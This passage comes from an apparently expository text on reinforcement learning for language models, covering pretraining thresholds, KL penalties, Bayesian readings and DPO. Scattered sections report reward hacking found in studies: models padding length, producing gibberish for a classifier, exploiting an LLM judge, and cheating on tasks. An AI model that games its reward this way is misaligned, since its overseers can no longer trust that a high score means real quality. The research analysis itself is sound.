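where the sum runs over all possible strings and E is the average over strings that the policy generates. The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make y more probable. Each string therefore pulls on the weights in proportion to its reward.

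If every string earns the same reward c, then c comes out of the sum:

∇J = c ∇ Σ π(y) = c ∇1 = 0

If every output earns the same reward, the expected update is zero, because the outputs' probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. In a finite sample the updates may not cancel exactly, and the weights can drift at random. Many algorithms reduce this noise by first subtracting an average from the reward. In GRPO, a method common in current work on reasoning, the policy generates a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the update.

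A single possible success hardly improves matters. Suppose that one string, y*, earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Then J is simply π(y*), and

∇J = π(y*) ∇ log π(y*)

If y* were text in the pretraining data instead, the data would supply the right tokens, and gradient descent would follow ∇ log π(y*), without the factor in front. A policy trained on reward has to sample y* before it can learn from it, and with π(y*) near 10⁻⁹⁴, it has essentially no chance of doing so.

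This argument depends on the reward being the same for nearly everything the model writes. If the reward varies with some feature of random text, a model can learn that feature without any pretraining.

### A reward for being understood

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried to train a language model partly through communication, as children seem to learn. They used a game with two networks:

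1. The speaker, which is the network in training, receives a passage and writes a summary of it.
2. The listener, a pretrained network with fixed weights, receives only the summary and answers a question about the passage.
3. The speaker's reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one.

The team first checked whether this reward was related to the quality of the language. They gave the listener passages with words scrambled or missing, and its answers got steadily worse as the damage increased. Removing only the most common words, such as "the" and "of", made little difference. The reward therefore contains some information about grammar, at least for a speaker that can already write something like a passage.

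The speaker was a small T5, a transformer with about 60 million weights, all initialized at random. Stöpler and colleagues expected starting from random weights to be difficult, so they first trained the model for several epochs to predict words in a 70-million-token sample of web text. They then alternated between word prediction and the game. In four runs the reward never rose, and the output quickly turned into nonsense. In exploratory runs they also mixed in ordinary training on example summaries, but that failed too.

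The team tuned the learning rate and other reinforcement-learning settings on the published T5, which has had far more pretraining. In the main text they report using these settings in every experiment, but their appendix mentions only the later experiments with the published model. If they did use the settings throughout, the learning rate may have been wrong for a much weaker model. Four failures with one group of settings are weak evidence that the approach cannot work, though the zero-gradient argument would lead us to expect them.

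The published T5 did learn to increase its reward in the same game, largely by copying more of the passage. Its summaries grew from about half the passage's length to more than 70 per cent of it. When the team subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the summaries became telegraphic, and one shrank to "(31 mi) above the Moon." Grammar did not improve under either reward. Pretraining evidently made the speaker's behaviour varied enough for the reward to shape, but the easiest ways to earn reward had little to do with better language.

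### Stories from six checkpoints

These experiments compare two very different amounts of pretraining. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) studied the range in between. They pretrained a small GPT-2 on text from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, and saved copies after 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words. They then gave each copy the same reward training.

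The model had to continue a fixed opening, "Once upon a time, in a faraway land", preceded by a promise of a long, magical tale. A pretrained language model with 8 billion weights acted as the teacher. It gave each story from 0 to 3 points for readability, for coherence and for creativity. Apart from a KL penalty, the reward was

R = [ (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/9 + α · L/100 ] / (1 + α)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the teacher's scores, L is the length of the story in words, and α = 0.4 sets the weight of a bonus for length. The bonus was presumably meant to encourage complete stories, since the teacher had instructions to give no points for anything shorter than a sentence. But 28 extra words are worth as much as one point from the teacher. The table shows how this works out for three stories from the experiment and an invented one.

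| Story | Teacher's scores | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-million-word model, early in training | 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 0.07 |
| Invented example, longer but no better | 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 0.23 |
| 90-million-word model, best story | 1, 2, 3 | 82 | 0.71 |
| 900-million-word model, best story | 2, 3, 3 | 76 | 0.85 |

The model that had seen only 20 million words scored close to zero both before and after reward training, but its stories became much longer. If the teacher gives nearly every story no points, the first part of the formula is constant and only the length varies. The updates then favour only longer stories, which a model can write without knowing any English.

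Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that the model needs between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining before this kind of feedback helps. The copies pretrained on 90 and 200 million words improved the most. The 900-million-word copy ended with the highest scores but gained less, and its stories were the shortest after training, so it apparently relied least on the length bonus. The team seems to have trained each copy only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

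After reward training, the copy pretrained on 90 million words averaged 2.3 points out of 9, more than the 500-million-word copy scored before reward training. The team therefore equates the reward training with another 410 million words of pretraining. They count it as only one million words of input, which makes it look extremely efficient.

The comparison favors reward training in several ways. The pretraining corpus had 90 million words, and the model went through it ten times, so the further 410 million words repeated text it had already seen. Fresh text might have helped more. The million words of input also leave out the roughly 20 million words that the model wrote during the 331,200 stories. (One million words is about three per story, fewer than the prompt contains, so the figure may be a count of the teacher's scores.) Reward training also took more computing time. Each copy needed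 20 hours on one graphics processor, while pretraining on all 900 million words took less than 10 processor-hours.

An average score of 2.3 is still very low. The teacher, whose instructions began with a request to be nice, gave 6 points to the best story from the 90-million-word copy, even though the story includes the phrase "she had never seen a star light thunder escort". The best story from the 900-million-word copy was about how great a story it was, and that praise may have raised its score without making the story any better.

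Reward training had almost no effect on tests of grammar. The 900-million-word copy chose the correct sentence from a pair 77.5 per cent of the time before and after. It got slightly better at tracking objects through a series of changes, improving from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. The teacher's score for coherence could have encouraged this, because the characters and objects in a coherent story must stay consistent.

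### Feedback in conversation

Other BabyLM studies from 2025 tried to teach small models to hold a conversation. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 135 million weights on 10 million words of talk between children and caregivers, going through the text ten times. They then compared two ways of improving its replies.

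In the first method, the model wrote a reply to something a caregiver had said, and an algorithm rewarded it. The team tried four rewards: word overlap with a larger model's reply, similarity in meaning to that reply, a quality score from another model, and the probability the larger model assigned to the reply. The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't need the model to generate replies during training. It uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. Here the good reply was what a child had said, and the bad one was a random utterance from elsewhere in the data.

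The main test was to choose between a real reply and a random one of the same length:

| Training after pretraining | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3 |
| Reward for shared words | 62.0 |
| Reward for similar meaning | 61.1 |
| Reward from a quality score | 60.6 |
| Reward for being probable | 63.7 |
| DPO with real replies | 68.4 |
| DPO with replies from a larger model | 64.9 |

All four rewards made the results slightly worse, even the last one, which rose clearly during training and so did give the model something to learn from. DPO with real replies helped, but the test pairs were made in the same way as the training pairs, which makes the improvement less impressive. The difference between the methods still makes sense, because DPO gives a weak model an example of a good reply, whereas the other method can only reward replies that the model manages to write.

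Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, also gave a small model good replies to learn from. The small model writes a turn in a conversation, a much larger model rewrites it, and the rewritten turn becomes the preferred one in a pair. They report that this training made the replies of a model pretrained on 100 million words more grammatical and better connected. In preliminary experiments, models with less pretraining tended to repeat themselves or become incoherent, and the gains from reward were inconsistent.

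Salhan and colleagues infer from this that reward training needs a minimum amount of data. Their figure of 100 million words is higher than the 20 to 50 million in the story experiment, but the two are hard to compare because keeping up a conversation over several turns is a different task from continuing one story, and the story experiment counted repeated words. The threshold probably depends a good deal on what the reward is for.

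Padovani and colleagues also describe a study by Nikolaus and Fourtassi that used a more specific reward. Parents often ask for clarification when a child's sentence is unclear, and the reward favoured sentences unlikely to prompt such a request. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its results on standard grammar tests were mixed or unchanged.

### Letting GPT-2 choose the words

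Researchers can make it harder for the policy to write nonsense instead of giving it good examples. In *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) trained policies with random starting weights to ask questions about pictures. The policy received a picture and an answer, such as a photograph of a cat and the word "black", and had to write a question with that answer. A separate pretrained network then tried to answer the question, and the policy earned a reward if that network ranked the intended answer highly.

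At each step, a pretrained language model limited which words the policy could use. For photographs this was GPT-2, which calculated each word's probability given the words before it. The policy could choose only words with a probability above 0.0075. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 133 of the 14,810 words in the vocabulary can pass this threshold. For a ten-word question, this cuts the number of possibilities from about 10⁴² to at most about 10²¹, and nearly all of those that remain are passable English.

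The table gives the proportion of questions that led to the intended answer. The simpler task used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and a vocabulary of only 86 words. (There the restricting model was a small network trained on similar questions, not GPT-2.)

| Policy | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Random start, KL penalty towards the language model | 0.17 | 0.01 |
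| Random start, language model restricts the words | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Pretrained on questions for the task | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Pretrained on these questions, then rewarded | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Of these studies, the first row comes closest to a pure test of reward without pretraining. With photographs, the policy learned essentially nothing, even though it could earn partial credit when the right answer was among the answering network's top ten. One of its questions was just the word "Amazing" repeated. Random drift may have caused this, because a policy that happens to write a word more often has more chances to reinforce it. With only 86 words to choose from, the policy did somewhat better, but its questions were still jumbles of words like "size", "sphere" and "blue". Such a jumble may sometimes give the answering network enough of a hint.

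Pulling the policy towards GPT-2 with a KL penalty did not help either. The penalty discourages unlikely words but still lets the policy pick them, so the policy has to explore the full vocabulary, whereas the hard restriction removes those words from the start.

Martin and colleagues describe their policy as learning language almost from scratch. The policy starts from random weights, but a separate model, GPT-2, supplies much of what pretraining would have taught it. GPT-2's prompt also included 100 example questions from the data set.

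The policy continues to depend on that model after training. The team trained another version meant to work without the restriction at test time, using a language model trained on the task's own questions as the guide. With coloured shapes it scored 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the version that kept the restriction. With photographs it scored only 0.07, compared with 0.35. It gave just 8 per cent of its probability to words the guide would have allowed, because it had learned to choose well from a short list of sensible words but not to identify those words itself.

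### Early checkpoints of larger models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in an ordinary pretraining run reward becomes useful. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and rewarded those copies for correct answers to school mathematics problems without first showing them worked solutions. The copy saved after 4 billion tokens improved from about 2 to 18 per cent on a standard test. By 10 billion tokens, training with reward alone did as well as the usual procedure of training on worked solutions first and then with reward.

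A success rate of 2 per cent may sound hopeless, but it is very different from zero. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem. If each has a 2 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

so about half the groups contain a correct answer to learn from. (The 2 per cent comes from a test with worked examples in the prompt, so the rate during training may have been lower.) If the chance were 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 300 would contain a correct answer.

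For copies saved before 10 billion tokens of pretraining, reward training worked with some random seeds and failed with others. The figure of 18 per cent comes from a successful run. In a failed run from the same copy, the model earned only a tenth of the full reward on held-out problems, which was the partial credit for putting an answer in the right format. The format bonus seems to have played the same role as the length bonus in the story experiment. The failure did not show in the reward on the training problems, which rose almost exactly as in the successful run.

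Direct reward training helped less on harder, competition-style problems. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four times as many weights scored higher before reward training but did not gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original model's pretraining increased the gain considerably. In a separate experiment, having the model write 64 answers per problem instead of 5 made little difference to the final result. The original pretraining data already contained an unusual amount of mathematics, so 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text might not have been enough.

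Shen and colleagues used chess to measure the effect of pretraining more precisely. Their models learned from records of human games, then from puzzles with lines of possible moves written out, and finally from a reward for solving puzzles. A model earned the reward only if every move in its solution was correct. They fitted the success rate R after reward training with the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

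where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on reward training, measured against a fixed reference amount C_ref. The first term sets the level, and a lower pretraining loss goes with a higher level. The second term sets the speed, since each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, g, to the success rate. Models with more pretraining tokens had a higher g, so they not only started ahead but also learned faster from the reward.

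The best way to divide computation between pretraining and reward training depends on how much is available. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reward training was 5 per cent when the total was small and 32 per cent when it was large. Starting reward training early from a weak model did not make up for the missing pretraining. Still, on hard puzzles, reward training sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5 per cent, although it also strengthened some wrong ones.

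A similar pattern appeared in language models with a billion weights, which Shen and colleagues pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. All their models learned from worked examples before receiving any reward, so none of these results shows how reward would change a model that starts from random weights.

More pretraining speeds up learning in chess, while the story model gained most after a moderate amount. Task difficulty probably explains at least part of this difference. On easy puzzles, the stronger chess models had little room to improve, and the relationship between pretraining and learning speed became less reliable. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports the largest relative gains when pretraining had included a small amount of difficult material, which left the model able to earn rewards but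 with plenty still to learn.

Rewards can also be made more frequent. *RLP* (2025) describes a way to use reinforcement learning on ordinary text. The model learns to write out some reasoning before predicting what comes next, and it can earn a reward throughout a document instead of only for a correct final answer. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights this way raised its average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19 per cent. But the method is used in the last phase of pretraining, when the model can already write reasoning that might be useful, whereas an untrained model would have to find such reasoning among its random strings.

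## GPT-2 tuned on human preferences and held close to its pretrained behaviour

A pretrained language model already writes text that people can compare, but training it on a reward can damage its existing abilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied to GPT-2 the method that had taught Hopper a backflip. To protect the model's English, the researchers penalised it for moving away from its pretrained behaviour.

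### Style and summaries

The GPT-2 model had 774 million weights and was tuned on four tasks. In two, it continued a book passage by 24 tokens, and people chose the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

In each comparison, people chose the best of four outputs. The reward model gave each output y a score r(y), and the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two options to four, turned these scores into predicted choices. The reward model started as a copy of pretrained GPT-2 with a new random last layer to produce the score, whereas Hopper's had started from random weights. It could already represent much about a sentence, so it mainly had to learn from the comparisons which differences people cared about.

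After tuning for style on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for positive text and 86 per cent for descriptive text. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no better results. The team also trained a model to score well on a classifier that rated Amazon reviews as positive or negative, but people preferred the model trained on human choices 77 per cent of the time.

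On the style tasks, it made no difference whether people judged only the original model's outputs or kept judging new ones during training. Relying only on early comparisons had sometimes failed in Pong, but GPT-2's first outputs presumably included enough cheerful and descriptive sentences for the reward model to learn from.

Summaries were harder. The team collected 60,000 comparisons for each kind of text, and here continuing to collect them during training did seem to help. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people preferred the tuned model's summary.

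| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before tuning | 96 | 91 |
| A summary written by a person | 96 | 84 |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45 | 40 |

The tuned 2019 model easily beat human writers but lost to the first three sentences of the text, which is suspicious. It had learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the text 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news.

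Copied sentences are usually true. When the team checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 6 and 6 before tuning. The people comparing summaries had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally before tuning, and those summaries were accurate, so the reward reinforced the habit. That does not explain why people preferred copied sentences to summaries by human writers. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some of the people comparing summaries simply checked for copying, which is quick to do. The judgements were also noisy. Two of these workers picked the same best Reddit summary 46 per cent of the time, and two of the researchers did so 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

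The starting behaviour greatly affected the result. When the team first trained GPT-2 on summaries written by people and then on preferences, it copied whole sentences only 6 per cent of the time for Reddit and 30 per cent for news. Its accuracy was also much lower, at 11 and 20 out of 30. The tuned model showed apparent good judgement in almost never copying a greeting such as "hi" from the start of a post, but this may have come from pretraining, since GPT-2 also skipped greetings before tuning.

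### The penalty and what happened without it

The policy did not receive r(y) itself as its reward. It received

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives to the output, π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning makes an output ten times as probable, the model pays β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, each time it produces it. Averaged over the tuned model's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives the KL penalty its name:

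KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

For the style tasks, π₀ was a GPT-2 that the team had first trained further on books. They adjusted β automatically during training to keep the divergence near 10 for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. Spread over 24 tokens, a divergence of 10 means a typical token is about one and a half times as probable under the tuned model as under the base model. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news.

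Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score highly on the review classifier, without any penalty for departing from its pretrained behaviour. It continued every opening with the same text, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. Training can evidently destroy a model's fluency if the reward doesn't require fluent English.

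In another version, the team added a bonus for randomness, so that the model could not settle on a single string. The output became more varied but was still gibberish. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a blank reference model. If u gives the same probability to each of N possible strings, then

KL(π, u) = log N − H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, the usual measure of its randomness. Rewarding entropy therefore pulls the policy towards u. The experiment combined pretrained starting weights with a reference that had learned nothing, and the starting weights alone did not keep the text in English.

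A weak penalty has a milder effect. In tests with a smaller GPT-2, a policy that could move further from the base model got higher classifier scores but produced less natural text.

### A reversed sign

At one point, a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Their explanation makes sense if "the reward" means the combined reward R. Reversing all of R gives

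−r(y) + β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

which pays the model for moving away from ordinary English. Reversing the penalty a second time restores its proper sign:

−r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The model then learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time, so they noticed the problem only when training had finished.

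The penalty for departing from GPT-2's pretrained behaviour kept the text fluent but could not prevent indecent content. GPT-2 had learned from many kinds of web pages and books, and the penalty allows anything that is reasonably common in them.

### The best policy under the penalty

There is an exact formula for the policy that earns the highest average R. Write J(π) for this average:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

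Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the average becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So J is highest when π = π*. This policy multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

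Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 0.5. The base model usually gives an evasive answer and occasionally a helpful one. The third answer is a nonsense string to which the reward model mistakenly gives a very high score.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.02 | 2 | 54.6 | 1.09 | 53% |
| Evasive | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 47% |
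| Nonsense | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 22,026 | 0.00002 | 0.001% |

The nonsense string has by far the highest reward, but the tuned model rarely produces it because the base model gives it such a low probability. If the base model gave all three answers the same probability, only the rewards would count, and the tuned model would produce the nonsense string 99.7 per cent of the time and the helpful answer 0.25 per cent of the time.

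The tuned model does not always give the helpful answer, because the penalty for doing so would cancel nearly all of the reward. A model that always gave it would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.02), or 1.96, for a net score of 0.04. The untuned model also averages 0.04, since it gets the reward of 2 one time in fifty and has no penalty. The mixture in the table averages 0.36.

The protection against nonsense is limited. Lowering β to 0.2 would raise the helpful answer's share to 86 per cent, but the tuned model would choose the nonsense string 14 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, it would choose the nonsense string nearly always, and the helpful answer almost never. The same problem would occur at β = 0.5 if the reward model gave the nonsense string a score of more than about 10.

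A real untrained model can produce far more than three strings. If it spreads its probability evenly over some 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, a single string needs a reward about 0.5 × ln 10⁹⁴ ≈ 108 higher than all the others to reach a probability of one half. With ordinary differences in reward, the best policy under the penalty would still produce almost entirely random tokens. The penalty doesn't favour English, whether the reward is too weak to overcome the random strings or strong enough to concentrate probability on an exploit.

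### The base model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. In the example, the odds of a helpful answer against an evasive one start at 1 to 49. The evidence favours the helpful answer by a factor of 54.6, so the odds become 54.6 to 49, or roughly even. Mingard and colleagues used the same rule for random networks, but their prior was over functions and came from the architecture, whereas this one is over texts and comes from pretraining.

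Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. The model would then always write the same text, which is undesirable however good that text is. The penalty changes the goal from finding the best text to matching a distribution of texts, which preserves the variety of the base model.

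The interpretation also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. For example, developers might want a model that never swears but otherwise stays the same. The target is then the base model's distribution with every text that contains a swear word removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. Developers can train a model towards this target, or reach it by leaving the base model unchanged and discarding any output that contains a swear word. A failure can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to it.

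The word "evidence" isn't quite accurate, though, because an observation has a definite probability under each hypothesis, while developers decide how much the reward counts by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on such choices. They also note that it doesn't explain why, in experiments, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

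### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π* also makes it possible to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

People compare answers to the same prompt, so both answers have the same Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. If y_w is the answer that a person preferred and y_l the other one, the loss is

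L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)) )

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is DPO, the method that helped the small conversational models when reward training did not. Each log-ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model, and it takes the place of the reward.

DPO gives the same result for the helpful and evasive answers. With rewards of 2 and 0, a person picks the helpful one 88 per cent of the time. To match that, the two log-ratios must differ by 2/β = 4. The reference model gave the helpful answer odds of 1 to 49, so the tuned model's odds are again 54.6 to 49.

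Now replace the reference with a model that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. It gives any string of n tokens the probability V⁻ⁿ, and the expression inside σ becomes

β [ log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) + (n_w − n_l) log V ]

where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the two answers. The last term compensates for the fact that longer strings are less probable under random choice. The rest is just the difference in log-probability, and nothing in it asks for fluent text. If the two answers are equally long, the loss asks only that the helpful one be 54.6 times as probable as the evasive one. A model that gives them 98 and 2 per cent satisfies this. So does a model that gives them 0.005 and 0.0001 per cent and spends everything else on nonsense.

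Even with a pretrained reference, the loss is computed only on the two answers. But the model normally starts as a copy of that reference, so it already writes fluently, and training only has to shift the answers' relative probabilities by the right amount. Comparisons could teach fluency if people often had to choose between good English and garbled text, but both answers usually come from a pretrained model, and fluency does little to explain which one people chose.

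Rafailov and colleagues normally use a model fine-tuned on good examples as the reference. If none is available, they recommend training one to imitate the preferred answers before DPO begins. They also found that the model can degenerate if the update isn't weighted by how far each pair is from the right order. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the log-ratios already rank correctly, which stops it from pushing the rejected answers down indefinitely.

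### From the optimum to actual training

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues could check this with the review classifier because its scores were known exactly. They estimated the best policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the usual number in their experiments, the small GPT-2's reward was still well below the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

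The difference is much larger with a random start, because the policy would almost never produce the outputs it needs to learn from. The 99.7 per cent figure describes what the objective favours, not what such a policy would find.

Two procedures can also have the same optimum and give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that replaces the reference model with the current policy from time to time. After two rounds, the best policy is

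π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) · exp(r(y)/β) = π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β)

up to scaling, which is exactly what halving β would give. Yet replacing the reference worked better than lowering β step by step. The suggested reason is that the new reference holds the policy in a region where the reward model has proved reliable.

Because of the direction of the KL divergence, the penalty punishes a model for writing what the base model would rarely write, but not directly for abandoning things the base model often wrote. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that a model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided that the base model already used them. For example, a model that keeps one-tenth of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions, and drops the rest has a divergence of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3, well below the 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive text.

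The penalty a program computes may differ from the one in the formula, because nobody can sum over all possible texts and programs instead estimate the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that a common estimation method pushes the weights in a systematically wrong direction. In its tests on mathematics with a model of 7 billion weights, the corrected versions always did better.

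A more basic doubt is whether the penalty achieves more than stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained policies on an imperfect imitation of it. For a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with and without a penalty. The penalty let policies score higher on the imitation, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. The paper warns that the result may depend on the training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the result as a reason to treat the Bayesian account as suggestive, since the equivalence to Bayesian inference holds only once training has converged.

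The pretrained baseline still matters despite these findings. A run that stops early stays near the base model because it has not trained long enough to move far from it. Ziegler and colleagues' policy without a penalty also started at the base model, and it began producing gibberish only because training continued.

### Dropping the penalty

Many recent systems are trained without a penalty for moving away from the base model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a pretrained model with 32 billion weights to solve competition mathematics by writing long chains of reasoning. The paper concludes that the penalty is unnecessary because such a model has to move far from its original behaviour. The model reached 50 per cent accuracy on a 2024 competition, compared with 30 per cent for plain GRPO. But the paper adds its other changes one at a time and never measures the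 effect of removing the penalty separately.

*DAPO* also used a very different reward from a sentiment classifier. A rule gave the model 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. If the nonsense string in the example received −1, no value of β would make tuning favour it. A penalty is therefore most useful when the reward is easy to fool, and a rule that checks an answer is much harder to fool than a network that scores style. However, the rule doesn't check the reasoning before the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, includes a separate reward for keeping to one language.

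In the first *DAPO* experiments, the answers to some problems still became almost identical, much as Korbak and colleagues would predict. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The team raised the upper limit from 20 to 28 per cent, so that rare tokens could become common more quickly, instead of bringing back the base model.

Other papers have also dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this "a common practice" and reports that it caused neither instability nor excessive optimisation of the reward. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps it but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

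The penalty doesn't always help when a model judges the outputs, though the case for it should be stronger there. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with a judge that gave its verdicts without reasoning first. The model learned to exploit the judge, and penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference. *Gradient Regularization*, by contrast, found that the choice of penalty and reference clearly affected quality. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward, so it is better to improve the reward.

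Keeping a model close to its base model can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied small policies that could earn a reward either by solving a problem or by cheating. In one setting, training would have reduced cheating if there had been no penalty for departing from the base model. A strong penalty preserved the base model's mixture of solving and cheating, and lowered accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent. The penalty helps only if the base model's mixture is better than the one that training would otherwise reach.

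A policy trained without a pretrained reference may still need some restraint. PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent state, regardless of the base model. *ReNCE* (2026) uses their automatic adjustment of β but measures the distance from the previous policy instead of the base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained some networks from scratch with a reward only at the end of each task. With GRPO, these networks got worse during training unless a penalty held them near the policy that had produced the latest outputs. Such a penalty stabilises learning, but its reference is only as good as the policy was a few steps earlier, so for a network with random weights the reference contains no information about language.

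## What tuning changes in a pretrained model and what it leaves

Reward can act only on text that a model produces, so tuning a pretrained model may only make some of its existing behaviour more common. It may also teach the model something new. Researchers can't tell which happened without knowing what the model learned in pretraining, and this is difficult because developers often keep their pretraining data secret. For example, if a tuned model begins to check its own answers, it may have learned this from the reward, or from thousands of worked solutions in its pretraining data that included such checks.

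Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models from scratch on open data.

### One format takes over

Nearly all the models learned from general mathematical text. Zhao and colleagues added different mixtures of three collections of worked problems, each with a recognisable form of answer:

| Collection | Worked problems | Form of the answer |
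|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function, always with the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language and formulas |

This let a program identify which collection an answer resembled, counting anything without recognisable code as ordinary language. The team then used PPO to train the models on school maths problems from the GSM8K data set. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whatever form the answer took.

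A model with 150 million weights, pretrained on all three collections, at first answered in a mixture of formats. Before it finished its first pass through the training problems, it was writing almost every answer as a TinyGSM function. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period.

Reward training makes correct answers more probable, so a format that gives more correct answers per attempt should grow at the expense of the others. For the small models, that format was usually TinyGSM. But the most accurate format at the start did not always win:

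| Weights | Worked problems in pretraining | Before reward training | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three collections | TinyGSM most accurate | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
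| 1 billion | All three collections | Ordinary language rarest, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |

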